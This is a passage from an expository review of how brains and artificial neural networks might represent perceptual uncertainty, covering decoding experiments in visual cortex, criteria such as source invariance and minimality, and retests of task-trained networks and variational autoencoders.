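Walker and colleagues sort the experiments by how much each relies on assumptions about the neural code. In a correlational study, researchers take an outside measure of uncertainty and look for brain activity that varies with it. In a brain-imaging experiment by Vilares and others, people saw a cloud of dots and estimated the centre of the distribution that produced it. The dots were either tightly or widely scattered, and activity in the early visual cortex rose with the scatter. But scatter is visible in the picture, so the activity could be a response to the scatter itself rather than to the uncertainty it causes.

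A code-driven study starts with a model of how activity depends on the orientation of a grating, including how much it varies from trial to trial. The experimenter then uses Bayes' rule to turn each recorded pattern into a distribution over orientations, and takes the width of that distribution as the decoded uncertainty. Van Bergen and others did this with human visual cortex in 2015. Lippl and colleagues report that the observers in that study appeared to take the decoded uncertainty into account probabilistically. *Subjective confidence reflects representation of Bayesian probability in cortex* (Geurts, Cooke and colleagues, 2022) found that people also reported less confidence when the decoded distribution was wider. *Contrast-related uncertainty is represented probabilistically in visual cortical activity* (2026) used contrasts of 1%, 5% and 10%, and found that the decoded uncertainty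 was greater at lower contrast and predicted behaviour.

The link with behaviour is evidence that the decoder measures something relevant to the task. But pan-probabilism is a problem here too, because an experimenter can compute such a distribution from any noisy signal that depends on orientation, whether or not the brain represents the distribution's width. Varying the contrast doesn't show that the brain represents uncertainty either, because an estimate of contrast would also change.

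### Holding the stimulus fixed

One approach is to hold the nuisance variable constant and look for uncertainty that arises inside the brain. In 2020 Edgar Walker and others recorded from monkeys' primary visual cortex (V1) and used neural networks to decode a likelihood function from each response. According to Lippl and colleagues, the activity carried information about whether the monkey judged an image to be high or low in uncertainty, even among trials with the same contrast.

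*Motion direction is represented as a bimodal probability distribution* (2023) reports a similar result for people judging the direction of moving patterns. Decoded uncertainty still predicted how variable the answers were after the analysis allowed for differences between people and for their lower precision in judging oblique directions. The coefficient was 5.93 (95% interval 1.98 to 9.96). The Bayes factor was 157, meaning the data were 157 times as probable if the effect existed as if it didn't.

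The philosopher John Morrison objected that the monkey experiment fixed the contrast but not the monkey's estimate of it. That estimate varies from trial to trial, and a later brain area could use it to compute uncertainty. Similarly, if it were always dusk, a slightly unreliable light meter might still read 0.4 on some evenings and 0.6 on others. A system relying on the meter would use a noise level of 7 mph in the first case and 8 mph in the second, so it would turn a speed reading of 30 mph into an estimate of 23.4 mph or 22.8 mph. The meter's activity would therefore predict the system's behaviour even though the darkness never changed and the meter represented only darkness.

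The 2023 result partly answers this objection. A misread meter changes how much weight the speed reading gets but doesn't make the reading noisier, whereas decoded uncertainty predicted how variable people's answers were. But a single cause could change the weight and also add noise. If a whole population of neurons responds weakly for a moment, its activity resembles the response to a fainter image and contains less information about direction. Morrison, writing on whether conscious perception itself assigns degrees of confidence, calls the evidence from outside the perceiver's own point of view "supportive but not decisive".

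### Two sources of uncertainty

Experimenters can also produce uncertainty in more than one way. Hénaff, Boundy-Singer and colleagues (2020), in *Representation of visual uncertainty through neural gain variability*, analysed recordings from V1 and V2, a later visual area, in macaque monkeys. The images were mixtures of drifting gratings, whose orientation is harder to judge when the contrast is lower or the gratings drift in a wider range of directions. The experiment combined two contrasts (100% and 33%) with five spreads of direction.

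Their hypothesis is that a neuron's average response encodes orientation, while random variation in its gain encodes uncertainty. The gain is a factor that multiplies the response. If m is the average number of spikes and σ is the standard deviation of the gain, then

variance of the spike count = m + σ²m²

The first term is the ordinary randomness of spiking. For one neuron, lowering the contrast raised σ from 0.10 to 0.25. Across all ten conditions, the correlation between σ and orientation uncertainty was 0.90 for that neuron, and the median correlation over all neurons was 0.49. The ratio of the variance to the mean, a more familiar measure of variability, had no systematic relation to uncertainty. The formula gives this ratio as 1 + σ²m, so it can stay the same when the gain becomes more variable if the mean response also falls. For example, it is 1.8 both for a neuron with m = 20 and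 σ = 0.2 and for one with m = 5 and σ = 0.4.

Hénaff and colleagues measured how much each neuron's gain variability changed when they lowered only the contrast, and when they increased only the spread. The two changes had a correlation of 0.69 across neurons, which they describe as approximate invariance to the source of uncertainty. Testing both sources gives better evidence than testing one, because it makes it less likely that gain variability reflects contrast alone. But the correlation would be just as high if an increase in spread always changed gain variability twice as much as a drop in contrast that created the same uncertainty. The result therefore shows that the same neurons respond to both sources, but doesn't establish that equal uncertainty produces equal activity.

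Gain variability also seems to depend on which feature is uncertain. V2 neurons distinguish textures, such as water and flowers, that V1 neurons do not. In V2, but not in V1, gain varied more for noise images without a distinctive texture than for textured images. A general signal of visual difficulty would not obviously produce this difference between the two areas.

Hénaff and colleagues explain these effects with a mechanism that divides each neuron's response by the noisy combined activity of its neighbours. When that combined activity is stronger, the noise matters less and the gain is steadier. This makes the hypothesis more biologically plausible, but it also means that gain variability could represent how weakly the neighbouring neurons respond, rather than uncertainty. A weak response accompanies uncertainty for these images but might not for others.

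In a related study, *How does V1 population activity inform perceptual certainty?*, the size of the V1 response, its dispersion and the variability of its gain were all useful predictors of how precisely a decoder could infer orientation, and gain variability was the best. Later brain areas could therefore use several signals, and the recordings don't establish which ones they use.

### Four criteria for representation

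Walker and colleagues judge claims about neural uncertainty by four criteria: sensitivity, specificity, invariance and functionality. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, define them for any feature s and neural response r. The response is sensitive if it carries information about the feature. They measure this as

sensitivity = I(s; r) / H(s)

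where H(s), the entropy, is how uncertain we are about the feature before seeing the response, and I(s; r), the mutual information, is how much of that uncertainty the response removes on average. The response is specific if the feature explains most of the response's variation. It is invariant if it doesn't carry information about other features, and functional if the rest of the brain uses it.

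These measures can mislead if the experimenter leaves out a relevant feature. Pohl and colleagues imagine looking for neurons that represent the ripeness of apples, using a variety in which ripe apples are red and unripe ones green. Neurons that respond only to colour will appear to represent ripeness. The experimenter can avoid this mistake by using a variety that sometimes stays green when ripe.

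The same reasoning applies to the light meter. Suppose clear days, foggy days and clear nights are equally common, and that fog and darkness both raise the noise from 5 to 10 mph. We are looking for the level of uncertainty about speed, which is low on clear days and high on foggy days and clear nights.

| | Light meter | Uncertainty unit |
|---|---|---|
| Activity on a clear day | 0 | 0 |
| Activity on a foggy day | 0 | 1 |
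| Activity on a clear night | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitivity, comparing only clear days and nights | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitivity, with all three conditions | 0.27 | 1 |
| Information about the source when uncertainty is high | 1 bit | 0 bits |

Without fog, the light meter scores perfectly. With fog, its reading removes only 0.25 of the 0.92 bits of entropy in the level of uncertainty. It also fails the invariance test, because its reading differs between fog and darkness even though both leave the system equally uncertain.

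Uncertainty depends on its causes, so even the ideal uncertainty unit gives some information about the weather, since an activity of 0 means that there is neither fog nor darkness. The test for invariance should be whether the activity gives any further information about the source once we know the level of uncertainty.

Functionality requires different evidence. Geurts and colleagues' finding about confidence is relevant because it connects decoded uncertainty with behaviour. But Pohl and colleagues point out that activity can spill over into a brain area that has no role in processing the feature. This activity would be related to the feature and might well predict behaviour, even though nothing used it. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to change the activity directly and see whether behaviour changes as expected.

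### Source invariance

Lippl and colleagues base their answer to representational indeterminacy on invariance. A representation has source invariance if it encodes the amount of uncertainty in the same way whatever caused it. They don't claim to be the first to propose this criterion. In their ideal case, a population of neurons responds equally to different combinations of rain and darkness that lead to the same uncertainty, and nobody can decode from the population which combination occurred.

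They add a requirement called feature specificity. Uncertainty about a car's speed should be represented separately from uncertainty about its distance, because otherwise the activity could reflect general confusion. An experimenter studying orientation could check this by making the colour or shape of the image harder to see and testing whether the supposed signal of uncertainty about orientation stays the same.

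One test for source invariance, cross-decoding, trains a probe on one source of uncertainty and tests it on another. In the car example, a probe trained on clear days and nights learns to convert an activity of 0 into a posterior width of 3.5 mph, and an activity of 1 into 4.5 mph. On a foggy day the correct width is 4.5 mph. The probe outputs this if it reads the uncertainty unit, but outputs 3.5 mph if it reads the light meter. The training data must exclude foggy days. Otherwise, if the network also has a fog detector, the probe can learn to combine it with the light meter and compute the uncertainty itself.

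A failed test is harder to interpret. If a population contains both a light meter and an uncertainty unit, the probe can't distinguish them during training and may rely on the light meter. It will then fail in fog even though the population does carry an uncertainty signal. Directly comparing the responses to foggy days and clear nights can help. They should be similar if uncertainty dominates the population's activity, and different if the sources of uncertainty dominate.

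Most real populations will probably fall between these extremes, and Lippl and colleagues accept that source invariance comes in degrees. A population might encode uncertainty reliably while also encoding some information about whether fog or darkness caused it. It might also be invariant to fog and darkness but not to the car's distance. Lippl and colleagues set no minimum number of sources, but say the evidence becomes stronger with more sources, particularly if those sources have little else in common.

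This is a reasonable way to weigh evidence, but it leaves the verdict partly to the experimenter. One of their suggestions is to count a population as representing uncertainty if a simple probe can decode uncertainty more easily than its sources. The result can depend on which probes count as simple and which sources the experimenter included. A stricter condition, minimality, requires the activity to keep only the information that the posterior needs. Researchers can apply it more easily to artificial networks, where they can record every unit. It may be too strict for a brain, which has other reasons to keep track of sources of uncertainty such as darkness.

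The approach also can't detect a representation of uncertainty if the estimate alone determines the uncertainty. Suppose a system always represents a car's distance as its measurement plus or minus 10%, so 10 metres becomes 9 to 11 and 15 metres becomes 13.5 to 16.5. No recording could distinguish this system from one that represents only a single number and leaves a later stage to add the 10% range. Lippl and colleagues therefore restrict their theory to systems that can represent different levels of uncertainty.

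### Which variable is the uncertainty about?

So far the experimenter has chosen the variable, usually orientation. The earlier example from Haefner and colleagues showed that choosing the intensities of small image features instead can reverse the conclusion about whether V1 activity consists of samples from a posterior.

The choice of variable can also make one code look like another. Orbán, Berkes and colleagues (2016) develop the sampling theory in *Neural Variability and Sampling-Based Probabilistic Representations in the Visual Cortex* and predict that the variability of neural activity directly encodes uncertainty. Under a rival theory, the probabilistic population code, neural activity is linearly related to the logarithm of a probability.

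Suppose V1 follows the sampling theory, and that the samples concern the intensities of small features. An experimenter averages the samples to get an intensity aᵢ for each feature i, and uses these to reconstruct the image. The experimenter knows that the image was a grating of fixed contrast, with every orientation s equally likely. If the reconstruction has Gaussian errors with variance σ², the log-probability of each orientation is

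log p(s | activity) = (1/σ²) Σ aᵢ Fᵢ(s) + constant

where Fᵢ(s) measures how much feature i overlaps with a grating at orientation s. (The squared error between the reconstruction and the grating has two other terms, but neither depends on s when every grating has the same contrast.) The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the neurons' average activity, exactly as a probabilistic population code requires. The same neurons therefore use a sampling code for small features and a population code for orientation. Haefner and colleagues note that recent work has found close relationships between models that researchers had regarded as mutually exclusive.

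The choice of variable also matters for source invariance. A faint, sharp grating and a bright, blurred one may leave the brain equally uncertain about orientation, but not about the intensity of each small feature. If V1 represents uncertainty about the small features, it should respond differently to the two images. An experimenter who tests whether responses match when uncertainty about orientation matches would then wrongly conclude that V1 represents only nuisance variables.

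### Likelihood or posterior?

Even if a population encodes a distribution over the right variable, that distribution could be the likelihood or the posterior. In the classic form of probabilistic population codes, early visual areas encode the likelihood and the prior is left to later areas, whereas in sampling theories the early areas already encode the posterior. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Optimizing Experimental Design to Distinguish Probabilistic Neural Codes* (Kuo and Walker, 2026) proposes to distinguish the two by changing the prior.

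In their design, an animal learns to judge orientations in two contexts, each with its own distribution of orientations, and a cue indicates which context applies. Neurons that encode the likelihood should respond to a given image the same way in both contexts, while the response of neurons that encode the posterior should change. For the speed network, the contexts might be a town road with speeds centred on 20 mph and a country road with speeds centred on 40 mph. A clear-day reading of 30 mph has the same likelihood on both roads, but the posterior is centred on 25 mph in town and 35 mph in the country.

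The experimenter trains two decoders on the recorded activity. The likelihood decoder outputs a likelihood, which the experimenter multiplies by the prior for the current context. The posterior decoder must produce the posterior from the activity alone. The information gap is the expected difference in cross-entropy between the best possible decoders of each type, so it measures how much worse the decoder that assumes the wrong code should do.

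If the neurons encode the likelihood, the posterior decoder can't tell which context applies, and has to average over both. The gap is then the average, over readings x and contexts c, of

KL( p(z | x, c) ‖ p(z | x) )

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and p(z | x) is the posterior for someone who doesn't know the context. After a reading of 30 mph, that person's posterior has two equal humps, at 25 and 35 mph, and the divergence is about 0.5 nats. If the two roads had the same prior, the gap would be zero. It would also nearly vanish if typical speeds were 20 mph on one road and 100 on the other, because the reading would then reveal the context. The best design lies somewhere in between.

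If the neurons encode the posterior, the likelihood decoder has trouble, but only when different readings lead to the same posterior. For example, a reading of 40 mph in town and one of 20 mph in the country both give a posterior centred on 30 mph. The activity would be the same, so the decoder couldn't output the right likelihood for both. Only pairs like this contribute to the gap, so in Kuo and Walker's calculations it was up to ten times smaller than the gap for likelihood coding.

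They tested the predictions on simulated neurons with noisy spike counts. With 500 neurons, the measured gap between the decoders approached the predicted gap as the number of trials increased. The predictions also held for at least ten task designs at each of three contrast levels, and for a more realistic model of neural noise. For low-contrast gratings, a good compromise between the two hypotheses was a pair of bell-curve priors centred about 30° apart, each with a standard deviation of about 20°. Priors with heavy tails worked badly because almost no two observations then lead to the same posterior.

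Data from a single context can't decide the question. When the prior never changes, the posterior is always the likelihood multiplied by the same function and rescaled, so either decoder can learn to convert between them. With a uniform prior, the likelihood and posterior have the same shape. Kuo and Walker checked this on 169 recording sessions from the Allen Institute's public data on the visual system, in which the prior stayed uniform because all orientations were equally common. The average difference between the decoders was 0.0024 ± 0.064, not significantly different from zero (p = 0.63).

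The results of a two-context experiment could still be ambiguous. If a population encoded both the likelihood and the context cue, it would supply everything both decoders need, so there would be no gap. Kuo and Walker acknowledge that the brain may use a mixture of the two codes, and that the calculation requires a reasonable generative model of the responses. A copycat network that merely passes on the camera's reading would count as encoding the likelihood, since its activity determines the likelihood and doesn't change with the prior. Evidence for posterior coding would be more informative, because the activity would have to combine the reading with what the animal had learned about each context.

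### A test that doesn't specify the code

*A General Method for Testing Bayesian Models using Neural Data* (Lengyel, Shivkumar and Haefner, 2023) compares relationships between posteriors with relationships between neural responses, so it doesn't have to assume an exact code. The method first finds a set of baseline images whose posteriors, under the model being tested, can be mixed to give the posterior for a new image. It then mixes the recorded responses to the baseline images in the same proportions to predict the response to the new image.

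On the road with tractors and cars, suppose one image gives a 90% probability of a tractor and another gives 10%. If a new image gives 70%, its posterior is three quarters of the first image's posterior plus one quarter of the second's. A neuron that fires 20 times a second for the first image and 4 times a second for the second should then fire 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 4 = 16 times a second for the new one.

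The prediction holds for any code in which mixing distributions mixes the responses in the same proportions, including sampling codes and distributed distributional codes, in which activity is linearly related to probabilities. Probabilistic population codes don't meet this condition. If the neuron's activity were linear in the log-odds instead, the neuron would fire about 15 times a second for the new image. So if a prediction fails, either the model of the world or the assumption about the code may be wrong.

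Lengyel and colleagues used the method to compare two models of V1 that could hardly be distinguished using behavioural data. One assumes that each image contains a single orientation, while the other allows several gratings at once. The data came from a simulated V1 with 128 hidden features. The baseline images were 20 single gratings, and the test images were 210 plaids, each the sum of two gratings. For a representative neuron, the two models made nearly identical predictions for most plaids, but where they differed, the model that allows several gratings had the smaller error (p = 0.03).

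The method therefore addresses which variables the probabilities concern, something decoding studies usually assume. It also includes a form of source invariance as a special case. If fog and darkness lead to the same posterior, and the model includes both, the neuron's average response should be the same for each. Lengyel and colleagues demonstrated the method only on simulated neurons, where they knew the true generative model and could confirm that this model made better predictions than either rival.

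## Do networks trained without probabilities develop them in their hidden layers?

When we train an artificial network, we can choose the generative model that produces the data, so we know the correct posterior for every input. We can then check whether training a network only to give accurate answers also makes it represent uncertainty. Emin Orhan and Wei Ji Ma concluded in *Efficient Probabilistic Inference in Generic Neural Networks Trained with Non-Probabilistic Feedback* (2017) that it does. In 2025, Kalburge and Lengyel repeated three of their tasks with a stricter test and concluded that it generally does not.

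### Nine tasks with ordinary feedback

Orhan and Ma used seven tasks from research on human and animal perception, plus two that combine networks:

| Task | What the network has to work out |
|---|---|
| Cue combination | One quantity, from two noisy signals |
| Coordinate transformation | The sum of two quantities, each with its own noisy signal |
| Kalman filtering | The current value of a changing quantity, from a sequence of noisy signals |
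| Binary categorisation | Which of two overlapping classes an orientation belongs to |
| Causal inference | Whether two signals have the same cause |
| Stimulus demixing | Which odours a mixture contains |
| Visual search | Whether a target is among four items |

The inputs are modeled on sensory neurons. In cue combination, each signal consists of spike counts from 50 simulated neurons, each of which responds most strongly to its own preferred value. The counts vary randomly around their averages. A number called the gain, which changes from trial to trial, multiplies all 50 averages. A higher gain produces more spikes and a more reliable signal.

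The main networks had 200 hidden units, each of which outputs a weighted sum of its inputs, or zero if the sum is negative. Training minimised squared error for quantities and cross-entropy for categories. The feedback was always the true value or the correct label, not a probability.

The trained networks came close to the best possible performance in all seven tasks. Models that ignored differences in reliability did much worse in every task except coordinate transformation, where the best estimate doesn't depend on the reliabilities. The theorems about squared error and cross-entropy imply that a large enough network with enough data should approach the right outputs, but they don't imply that small networks can do it. Orhan and Ma found that the number of hidden units needed for a fixed level of performance grew more slowly than the number of inputs in every task. In the worst case, doubling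 the inputs required about 1.5 times as many hidden units.

The networks also generalized to levels of reliability that were not in their training data. In one test of cue combination, a network was trained on 50 examples in which the gains of the two signals were either both 5 or both 25. It was then tested on every pairing of 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25. Its root-mean-square error was only 10.9% above the optimum, and it gave more weight to the more reliable signal even though the two had always been equally reliable in training.

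### Grafting a hidden layer onto another network

A network's accurate estimates don't show that its hidden layer encodes the width of the posterior. To test whether it does, Orhan and Ma trained a network on two signals, froze its hidden layer and built that layer into a larger network that also received a third signal. They then trained the rest of the larger network to combine all three signals.

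Suppose a camera and a radar give speed readings of 24 and 28 mph, and all speeds are equally likely beforehand. On a clear day, when both have a noise variance of 25, their combined estimate is 26 mph with a variance of 12.5. In fog, when both have a noise variance of 100, the estimate is still 26 mph but the variance is 50. A microphone, which fog doesn't affect, then gives a reading of 32 mph with a variance of 25. The best estimate from all three is 28 mph on the clear day and 30 mph in fog. If the frozen layer carried only the figure 26, the larger network could not get both answers right.

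Orhan and Ma's combined networks came close to the optimum, so the frozen layers must have kept much of the information about width. This was also true when the original network had learned coordinate transformation instead of cue combination, and when training minimised absolute error instead of squared error.

### Why the width is easy to find

The width was already in the input. If all values are equally likely beforehand, the best estimate in cue combination is approximately

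estimate = Σ φᵢxᵢ / Σ xᵢ

where φᵢ is the preferred value of neuron i, xᵢ is its spike count, and the sums run over both populations. The posterior variance is a constant divided by the total number of spikes. Suppose the camera's neurons fire 30 spikes with an average preferred value of 20 mph, and the radar's fire 10 spikes with an average of 28 mph. The estimate is (30 × 20 + 10 × 28)/40 = 22 mph. The camera gets three times the weight because it sent three times as many spikes, and no step in the calculation estimates how reliable either instrument is.

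This makes the 50-example result weaker evidence about uncertainty. A network that has learned to average the preferred values of all the spikes will weight unequal signals correctly without further training. Orhan and Ma give a similar explanation, attributing the generalisation partly to the fact that multiplying all the spike counts by the same number leaves the best estimate unchanged, and partly to how networks of this kind behave outside their training data.

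Orhan and Ma also examined how the hidden layers encoded width. In coordinate transformation, the average hidden activity hardly depended on the input's strength, or gain (a correlation of 0.09), but a stronger input concentrated the activity in fewer units (a correlation of 0.81 with a measure of sparsity). Most weights from the inputs were negative, so a stronger input silenced more units, and the remaining units responded more strongly. In causal inference, where the output has to change with the gain, the average activity encoded the width instead. When they changed the output layer so that it divided by the total hidden activity, the average activity encoded the width in the first group of tasks too. The encoding of uncertainty therefore seems to be a side effect of making the output depend on the gain in the right way.

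Orhan and Ma expected that researchers could usually decode the width of the posterior from hidden activity, because even a few random combinations of the inputs preserve much of their information. This is a reasonable explanation of their result, but it also means that the result could have occurred even if the network had learned nothing about uncertainty.

### Sufficient but not minimal

The copycat network, in which training changes only the weights after the hidden layer, also passes the grafting test. Its hidden layer gives the readings of 24 and 28 mph and the state of the weather to the network with the microphone, and the rest of that network can work out the correct answer from these.

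Kalburge and Lengyel therefore require the hidden layer to be minimal as well as sufficient. Their criterion, the functional information bottleneck, describes the ideal hidden activity r* as the solution to

minimise I(X; r) subject to I(z; X | r) ≤ α

Here X is the input, r is the hidden activity, and z is the quantity to estimate. I(X; r) is the information that r keeps about X, and I(z; X | r) is the information about z that X contains but r has lost. α sets how much of this loss we will tolerate, and α = 0 requires exact sufficiency.

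On a clear day, readings of 24 and 28 mph lead to the same posterior as readings of 20 and 32 mph. A minimal layer, unlike the copycat's layer, responds identically to both pairs. Minimality also implies source invariance, since a layer that distinguished fog from darkness when both led to the same posterior would keep information that isn't needed for the posterior.

If a layer meets both requirements, Kalburge and Lengyel call it a strong probabilistic representation. It no longer contains the irrelevant information, so no later stage can recover it. A weak representation may contain other information, as long as a linear probe, which takes only weighted sums of the activity, can read out the posterior. Later stages can then ignore the other information.

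### The retest

Kalburge and Lengyel used squared error to train networks on cue combination, coordinate transformation and Kalman filtering. For the first two tasks, they used Orhan and Ma's design, with 100 input neurons and 200 hidden units. For Kalman filtering, they used a recurrent network, which carries its hidden activity forward from one time step to the next. It had 13 hidden units and received sequences of 40 noisy readings. The noise variance was constant within a sequence, but the network did not receive its value.

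There were three training conditions. In the first, the networks trained on all five levels of gain or noise from 0.25 to 1.25. In the interpolation condition, they trained on 0.25 and 1.25 and were then tested on the levels in between. In the extrapolation condition, they trained on 0.25 and 0.5 and were then tested on higher levels. Their outputs stayed close to optimal in the first two conditions and were somewhat worse in the third.

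After training, Kalburge and Lengyel fitted three kinds of probe to the hidden activity. They used a large nonlinear probe to predict the correct posterior, divided into 200 to 300 narrow bands, as a test of sufficiency. They used a linear probe to predict the same posterior as a test for weak representations. They used an input probe to reconstruct the original spike counts or, in Kalman filtering, the reading from 0, 1, 2, 4 or 7 steps earlier. The input probe should do badly if the layer is minimal.

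They compared the results with two reference networks: the copycat, and one they had built so that its hidden activity encoded the correct posterior. The copycat for Kalman filtering stored the 13 most recent readings.

| Task | Could a probe find the posterior? | Did the layer discard irrelevant input? | Could a linear probe find the posterior? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue combination | Yes, but extrapolation networks lost the width late in training | Little more than the copycat, except in extrapolation, where useful information went too | Yes, but also in the copycat |
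| Coordinate transformation | Yes | Little more than the copycat | Better than in the copycat, worse than in the constructed layer |
| Kalman filtering | Worse than in either reference network | Partly, especially older readings | Little sign of it |

None of the networks had a strong representation. In cue combination they met the weak standard, but so did the copycat. In coordinate transformation, the linear probe did worse than the nonlinear one by about as much after training as before. The improvement over the copycat therefore seems to come from having a layer of nonlinear units rather than from what the network learned.

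The extrapolation result in cue combination is particularly strong evidence against the idea that a network that makes good estimates also represents uncertainty. Early in training, the nonlinear probe could recover the posterior well. The hidden layer lost information as training continued, and by the end the probe did no better than a system given the posterior mean and a fixed width.

An earlier version of the work, *Probabilistic representations fail to emerge in task-optimized neural networks* (2025), also varied the size of the initial weights, which can affect how much structure a hidden layer develops. None of the settings led to adequate compression. Some networks learning coordinate transformation discarded input information at first, but then kept more of it as the posterior became easier to decode.

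### Could the networks have passed?

Squared error depends only on the output, so training put no direct pressure on the hidden layer to discard information that the output ignores. The networks also had twice as many hidden units as inputs.

Kalburge and Lengyel addressed the second point by shrinking the hidden layer for cue combination from 200 units to as few as 6. They reasoned that if the layer could learn a probabilistic representation, performance should hardly change until it had fewer than four units, because four numbers suffice for the task. Instead, performance became considerably worse, and the networks lost information about uncertainty. But the decline may be partly because the best estimate requires a division, which a handful of units that only add, subtract and cut off at zero can't do accurately.

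In coordinate transformation, the networks' design ruled out an exact strong representation. The posterior variance of the sum is proportional to 1/n₁ + 1/n₂, where n₁ and n₂ are the total spike counts of the two populations. Counts of 10 and 40, 40 and 10, or 16 and 16 all give 1/8. If the average preferred values are also the same, a minimal layer should respond identically in all three cases. But a hidden unit computes a weighted sum, an₁ + bn₂ plus a constant. It can respond equally to the first two cases only if a = b, and then the weighted sum is 50a in those cases and 32a in the third. So no single layer of such units can encode only the posterior. The constructed reference layer avoided this problem because Kalburge and Lengyel calculated its activity from the correct posterior, not from the spikes.

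However, the networks could have come much closer than they did. Two weighted sums from each population, the total number of spikes and the sum of the neurons' preferred values weighted by their spike counts, contain nearly all the information needed to compute the posterior. A layer could have depended on the 100 spike counts only through these four numbers, but the trained layers didn't.

In Kalman filtering, the limit of 13 units still left enough room to store the recent readings that matter. At each step, the hidden quantity keeps only 75% of its previous value and a random change is added, so old readings soon stop mattering. We calculate from Kalburge and Lengyel's settings that even at the highest noise level, the five most recent readings carry about 98% of the weight in the best estimate. They found that networks with only 5 hidden units didn't develop probabilistic representations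 either, but those networks could still have estimated the quantity well enough by storing recent readings.

Tracking the noise also improves predictions only slightly in this task. Once it has settled, a filter that always moves its prediction halfway towards the new reading has a root-mean-square error at most about 11% above the optimum at the lowest noise level and 3% at the highest. A network could therefore achieve most of the possible reduction in its loss without representing how noisy the current sequence is. This fits the finding that the posterior became harder to decode during training. It also weakens Orhan and Ma's argument that accurate Kalman filtering shows that a network must encode the posterior's width.

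These limitations make the retest weaker evidence that such networks cannot develop probabilistic representations. They don't affect its main conclusion, that good performance on these tasks isn't enough to produce them.

### Is minimality the right standard?

A system may have good reason to keep information that its current task doesn't require. A pedestrian judging a car's speed doesn't need its colour, but may need it a minute later to describe the car to the police. Kalburge and Lengyel accept this and offer the weak standard in response. They also apply minimality only to particular circuits, not to whole brains or pathways, since the eye's receptors have to keep information that later areas will discard.

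But the weak standard can be too easy to meet. If neuron i fires f_i(z) spikes on average for a value z at a gain of 1, and the neurons cover the range of values evenly, then with a flat prior

log p(z | x) = Σ xᵢ log f_i(z) + constant

The gain affects only the constant, so a linear probe can read the whole posterior from the raw spike counts. This is why the copycat passes in cue combination. Kalburge and Lengyel call that case trivial and place more weight on coordinate transformation, where a linear probe cannot read the posterior from the raw input. The weak standard is therefore informative only for tasks where the posterior is hard to read from the input, so we have to check first whether the copycat passes.

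The results also depend on the probes. Kalburge and Lengyel used large ones so that a failure to decode something would be unlikely to be due to a weak probe. This is a sensible way to test whether information is present, but a later layer of the network may be much less powerful than the probe. If only a very large probe can reconstruct the input, simpler circuits may be unable to use that information in practice, a possibility that Kalburge and Lengyel raise and leave to future work. In *Learning optimal representations with the decodable information bottleneck*, Vedantam, Schwab and colleagues define what a representation keeps and discards relative to a chosen family of decoders. Under that definition, the same hidden layer could be minimal for a linear decoder and far from minimal for a large network.

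Minimality also doesn't show that the system uses what the layer represents. A layer could have one unit for the posterior mean and another for the posterior variance, followed by an output that depends only on the mean. The layer would be sufficient and minimal, but deleting the variance unit would not change the output. In the terms of Pohl and colleagues, the information bottleneck tests invariance but not functionality, so a system can pass Kalburge and Lengyel's test even if the use claim is false of it. A system could also fail the test because it keeps extra information, yet use the posterior exactly as probability theory requires.

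The tasks are also small. Kalburge and Lengyel reply that they need tasks where the correct posterior is known, and that people and animals appear to take uncertainty into account in these tasks. With photographs, nobody could tell whether a probe had found the right posterior. They suggest moving to artificial images from a known generative model, and to other kinds of network, including transformers. So far, their results apply to small networks with one hidden layer, trained on one task at a time. Computing a posterior once and keeping it would be more useful in a network that had to reuse the same layer for many tasks.

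### Networks built from probabilities

The opposite can also happen: engineers can build a probability distribution into a network that then works just as well without it. Lippl and colleagues use the variational autoencoder as an example. For each number in the compressed image, or code, the first half of the network (the encoder) outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The network draws a random value from that bell curve, and its second half, the decoder, rebuilds the image from the values drawn. The loss is the error in the rebuilt image plus a penalty,

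½ Σ (μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²)

which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the encoder's distribution to a standard bell curve. In the theory behind the design, the standard bell curve is the prior over the hidden causes of an image, and the encoder's distribution approximates the posterior.

In *From Variational to Deterministic Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Sajjadi and colleagues (2019) pointed out that drawing a random value is the same as adding noise of size σ to μ before it enters the decoder. Engineers have long added noise during training to make networks respond smoothly, so that similar codes produce similar images. Ghosh and colleagues asked whether the distribution did anything more than this. They removed the noise, so that each image had a single fixed code, and replaced the old penalty with two others, one that discouraged large codes and one that kept the decoder smooth.

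To generate new images, they fitted a mixture of ten bell curves to the codes after training and drew new codes from it. They measured quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better images:

| Network | Handwritten digits | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 17.7 | 103.8 | 45.5 |
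| Fixed codes, penalty on the decoder's weights | 8.7 | 74.2 | 48.0 |
| Fixed codes, limit on how sharply the decoder can respond | 11.7 | 75.3 | 41.0 |
| Fixed codes, no added penalties | 10.7 | 76.5 | 45.1 |

Even the plain autoencoder in the last row did at least as well as the variational one on all three sets, but only with the mixture. When Ghosh and colleagues fitted a single bell curve instead, the plain autoencoder's score worsened from 10.7 to 58.7 on digits and from 45.1 to 127.9 on faces. So generating images required a probability distribution over codes, but the network didn't need a separate distribution for each image, because one fitted afterwards to the whole set was enough.

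Their experiment with molecules tests the effect of σ, the size of the noise, which a standard variational autoencoder sets separately for each input. With the standard model, 28% of the generated molecules were chemically well formed. Removing the noise raised this to 72%, and keeping the noise but using the same σ for every input raised it to 76%. A fixed σ can't represent more uncertainty about one input than another, so here the network did better without the only component that could represent that difference. On images, fixing σ had mixed effects.

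Other work shows that the probabilistic parts can be replaced. *Batch norm with entropic regularization turns deterministic autoencoders into generative models* (2020) reaches the same goal with a different regulariser. Ghosh and colleagues also note that the VQ-VAE, then the most successful design of this family for images and audio, assigns each input a fixed code, although it is called a variational autoencoder.

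Lippl and colleagues conclude that the variational autoencoder's code is arguably not a probabilistic representation, even though its designers defined it as a distribution. The evidence shows that a network can generate good images without these distributions, but not that a trained variational autoencoder fails to use the ones it has. Generating an image from a random code doesn't depend on how uncertain the network was about some other image. A better test would use a task that does depend on uncertainty, such as combining a sharp photograph and a blurred one of the same face. If σ is larger for the blurred photograph, and a later stage gives that photograph's code correspondingly less weight, then the network is using σ as a measure of uncertainty.

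## Would transfer to new tasks break the tie?

Combining a sharp photograph with a blurred one would test whether a network uses its measure of uncertainty in one task. But whatever the network did, someone could still fit a generative model to it or describe it as a rule of thumb. Lippl and colleagues therefore propose a test with two tasks. The experimenter infers a generative model from behaviour on the first task, then uses it to predict behaviour on the second, at levels of uncertainty that the system has not practised in that task. If the predictions hold, the system shows probabilistic transfer.

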